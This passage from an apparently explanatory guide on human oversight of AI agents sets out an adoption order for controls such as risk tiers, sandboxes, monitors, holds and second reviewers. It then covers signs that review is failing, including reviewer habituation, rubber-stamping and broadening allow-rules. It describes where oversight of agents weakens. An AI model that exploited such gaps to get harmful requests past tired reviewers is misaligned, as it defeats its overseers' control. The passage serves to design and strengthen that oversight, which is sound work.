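Breaking plans into checkable steps helps outmatched reviewers catch more, even when it saves no time. In the last section's invented example, splitting plans into steps and then judging the whole raised the catch rate from 30% to 62%. At that rate, the team would stop 5.6 a day instead of 2.7 if it read all 108 flagged requests. But at 22 minutes each, it could read only 82. If the rest ran unread, the team would still stop about 4.2 a day.

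### What to adopt first

For most organisations the following order makes sense.

1. **Plant cases in the present queue.** This shows which column of the table the organisation is in. It takes about a week and requires no decision about the other designs.
2. **Set risk tiers and put routine work in a sandbox.** Tiers bring the largest gain for the least effort, and they keep working if a monitor later fails.
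3. **Limit each reviewer's load, and decide what happens to the excess.** A limit without tiers would leave reviewers with a random 450, so it should not come earlier. It shouldn't come much later either, because people tend to add requests to the top tier and rarely remove them.
4. **Add a monitor, at first without letting it act.** For a few weeks it only scores requests, while planted cases show what it misses. It can then choose what people see, and block outright where the harm would be permanent.
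5. **Hold permanent actions.** Software can do this easily, but a hold needs somebody to look during the wait, and the monitor has by now freed some of the reviewers' time.
6. **Give flagged requests a second reviewer.** Before the monitor, reading the top tier twice would have taken 900 reviews. Reading the flagged requests twice takes 217.
7. **Split consequential plans into checkable steps.** This takes longest, because somebody has to write the checks for each kind of plan.

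The seventh item should move up to third if reviewers miss planted cases even when they see them one at a time with no deadline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests another test, in which reviewers try to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened and where someone could have intervened. If a rested reviewer can't do this, a shorter queue won't help much.

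Requests will still exceed the limit on some days. *Risks and Controls* proposes slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would respond by narrowing what the agents may do or requiring a second approver, and would record each approval against a named person. A second approver doubles the work when the team has the least time for it, so the organisation should narrow or pause the agents first. Reviewers therefore need the authority to pause an agent, withdraw its access and undo its work, as well as refuse a request.

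### Signs that the review is failing

A review process that works at first can fail within months, even if nobody changes it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public software projects over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest. Approvals of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

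The agents' code may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Planted cases could test this, because a reviewer who approves more for good reasons will still catch them.

The study also found that the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that the requests mostly spent longer in the queue and that people spent less time inspecting them. A manager could easily mistake the longer total for greater care, so an organisation should record when a reviewer opens a request as well as when the agent submits it.

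They recommend checking long runs of approvals, but how suspicious a run is depends on the queue. Under the original assumptions, a careful reviewer would refuse about 1.3% of ordinary requests, and so approve 50 in a row about half the time. The same reviewer would refuse 6.7% of the requests that the monitor flags, and so approve 50 in a row only about 3% of the time. An independent second reviewer who reads all 108 flagged requests each day should refuse about seven, so even one day without a refusal is a reason to investigate.

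A falling catch rate is harder to interpret. If the rate drops as the day goes on, the reviewer is probably tired. If it drops over months, even for the first requests of the morning, the reviewer may be losing the ability to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can happen when people use AI for a long time. A sudden drop after a new agent arrives suggests that the agent's plans are harder to judge.

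| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer planted cases | Fatigue, fading skills or harder plans, depending on when the drop occurs | For fatigue, lower the personal limit. For fading skills, have reviewers do some of the agents' work themselves. For harder plans, bring in a specialist or require checkable steps |
| Review times bunch at a few seconds | Habit, usually from too many trivial requests on the same screen | Move trivial requests to a lower tier or the sandbox, and make reviewers type what a destructive command will delete |
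| The oldest request in the queue is older every week | Agents submit more than reviewers can read | Pause low-priority agents and limit open requests per agent, then add reviewers. Never let a request run because nobody answered |
| Allow-rules become broader | Users are tired of prompts about harmless work | Adjust the sandbox so that harmless work causes fewer prompts, make rules expire, and offer exceptions for one exact action |
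| The second reviewer never refuses anything | The second reviewer copies the first, or has the same blind spots | Hide the first answer and plant cases with a false approval. If the two still miss the same cases, choose someone with different training |
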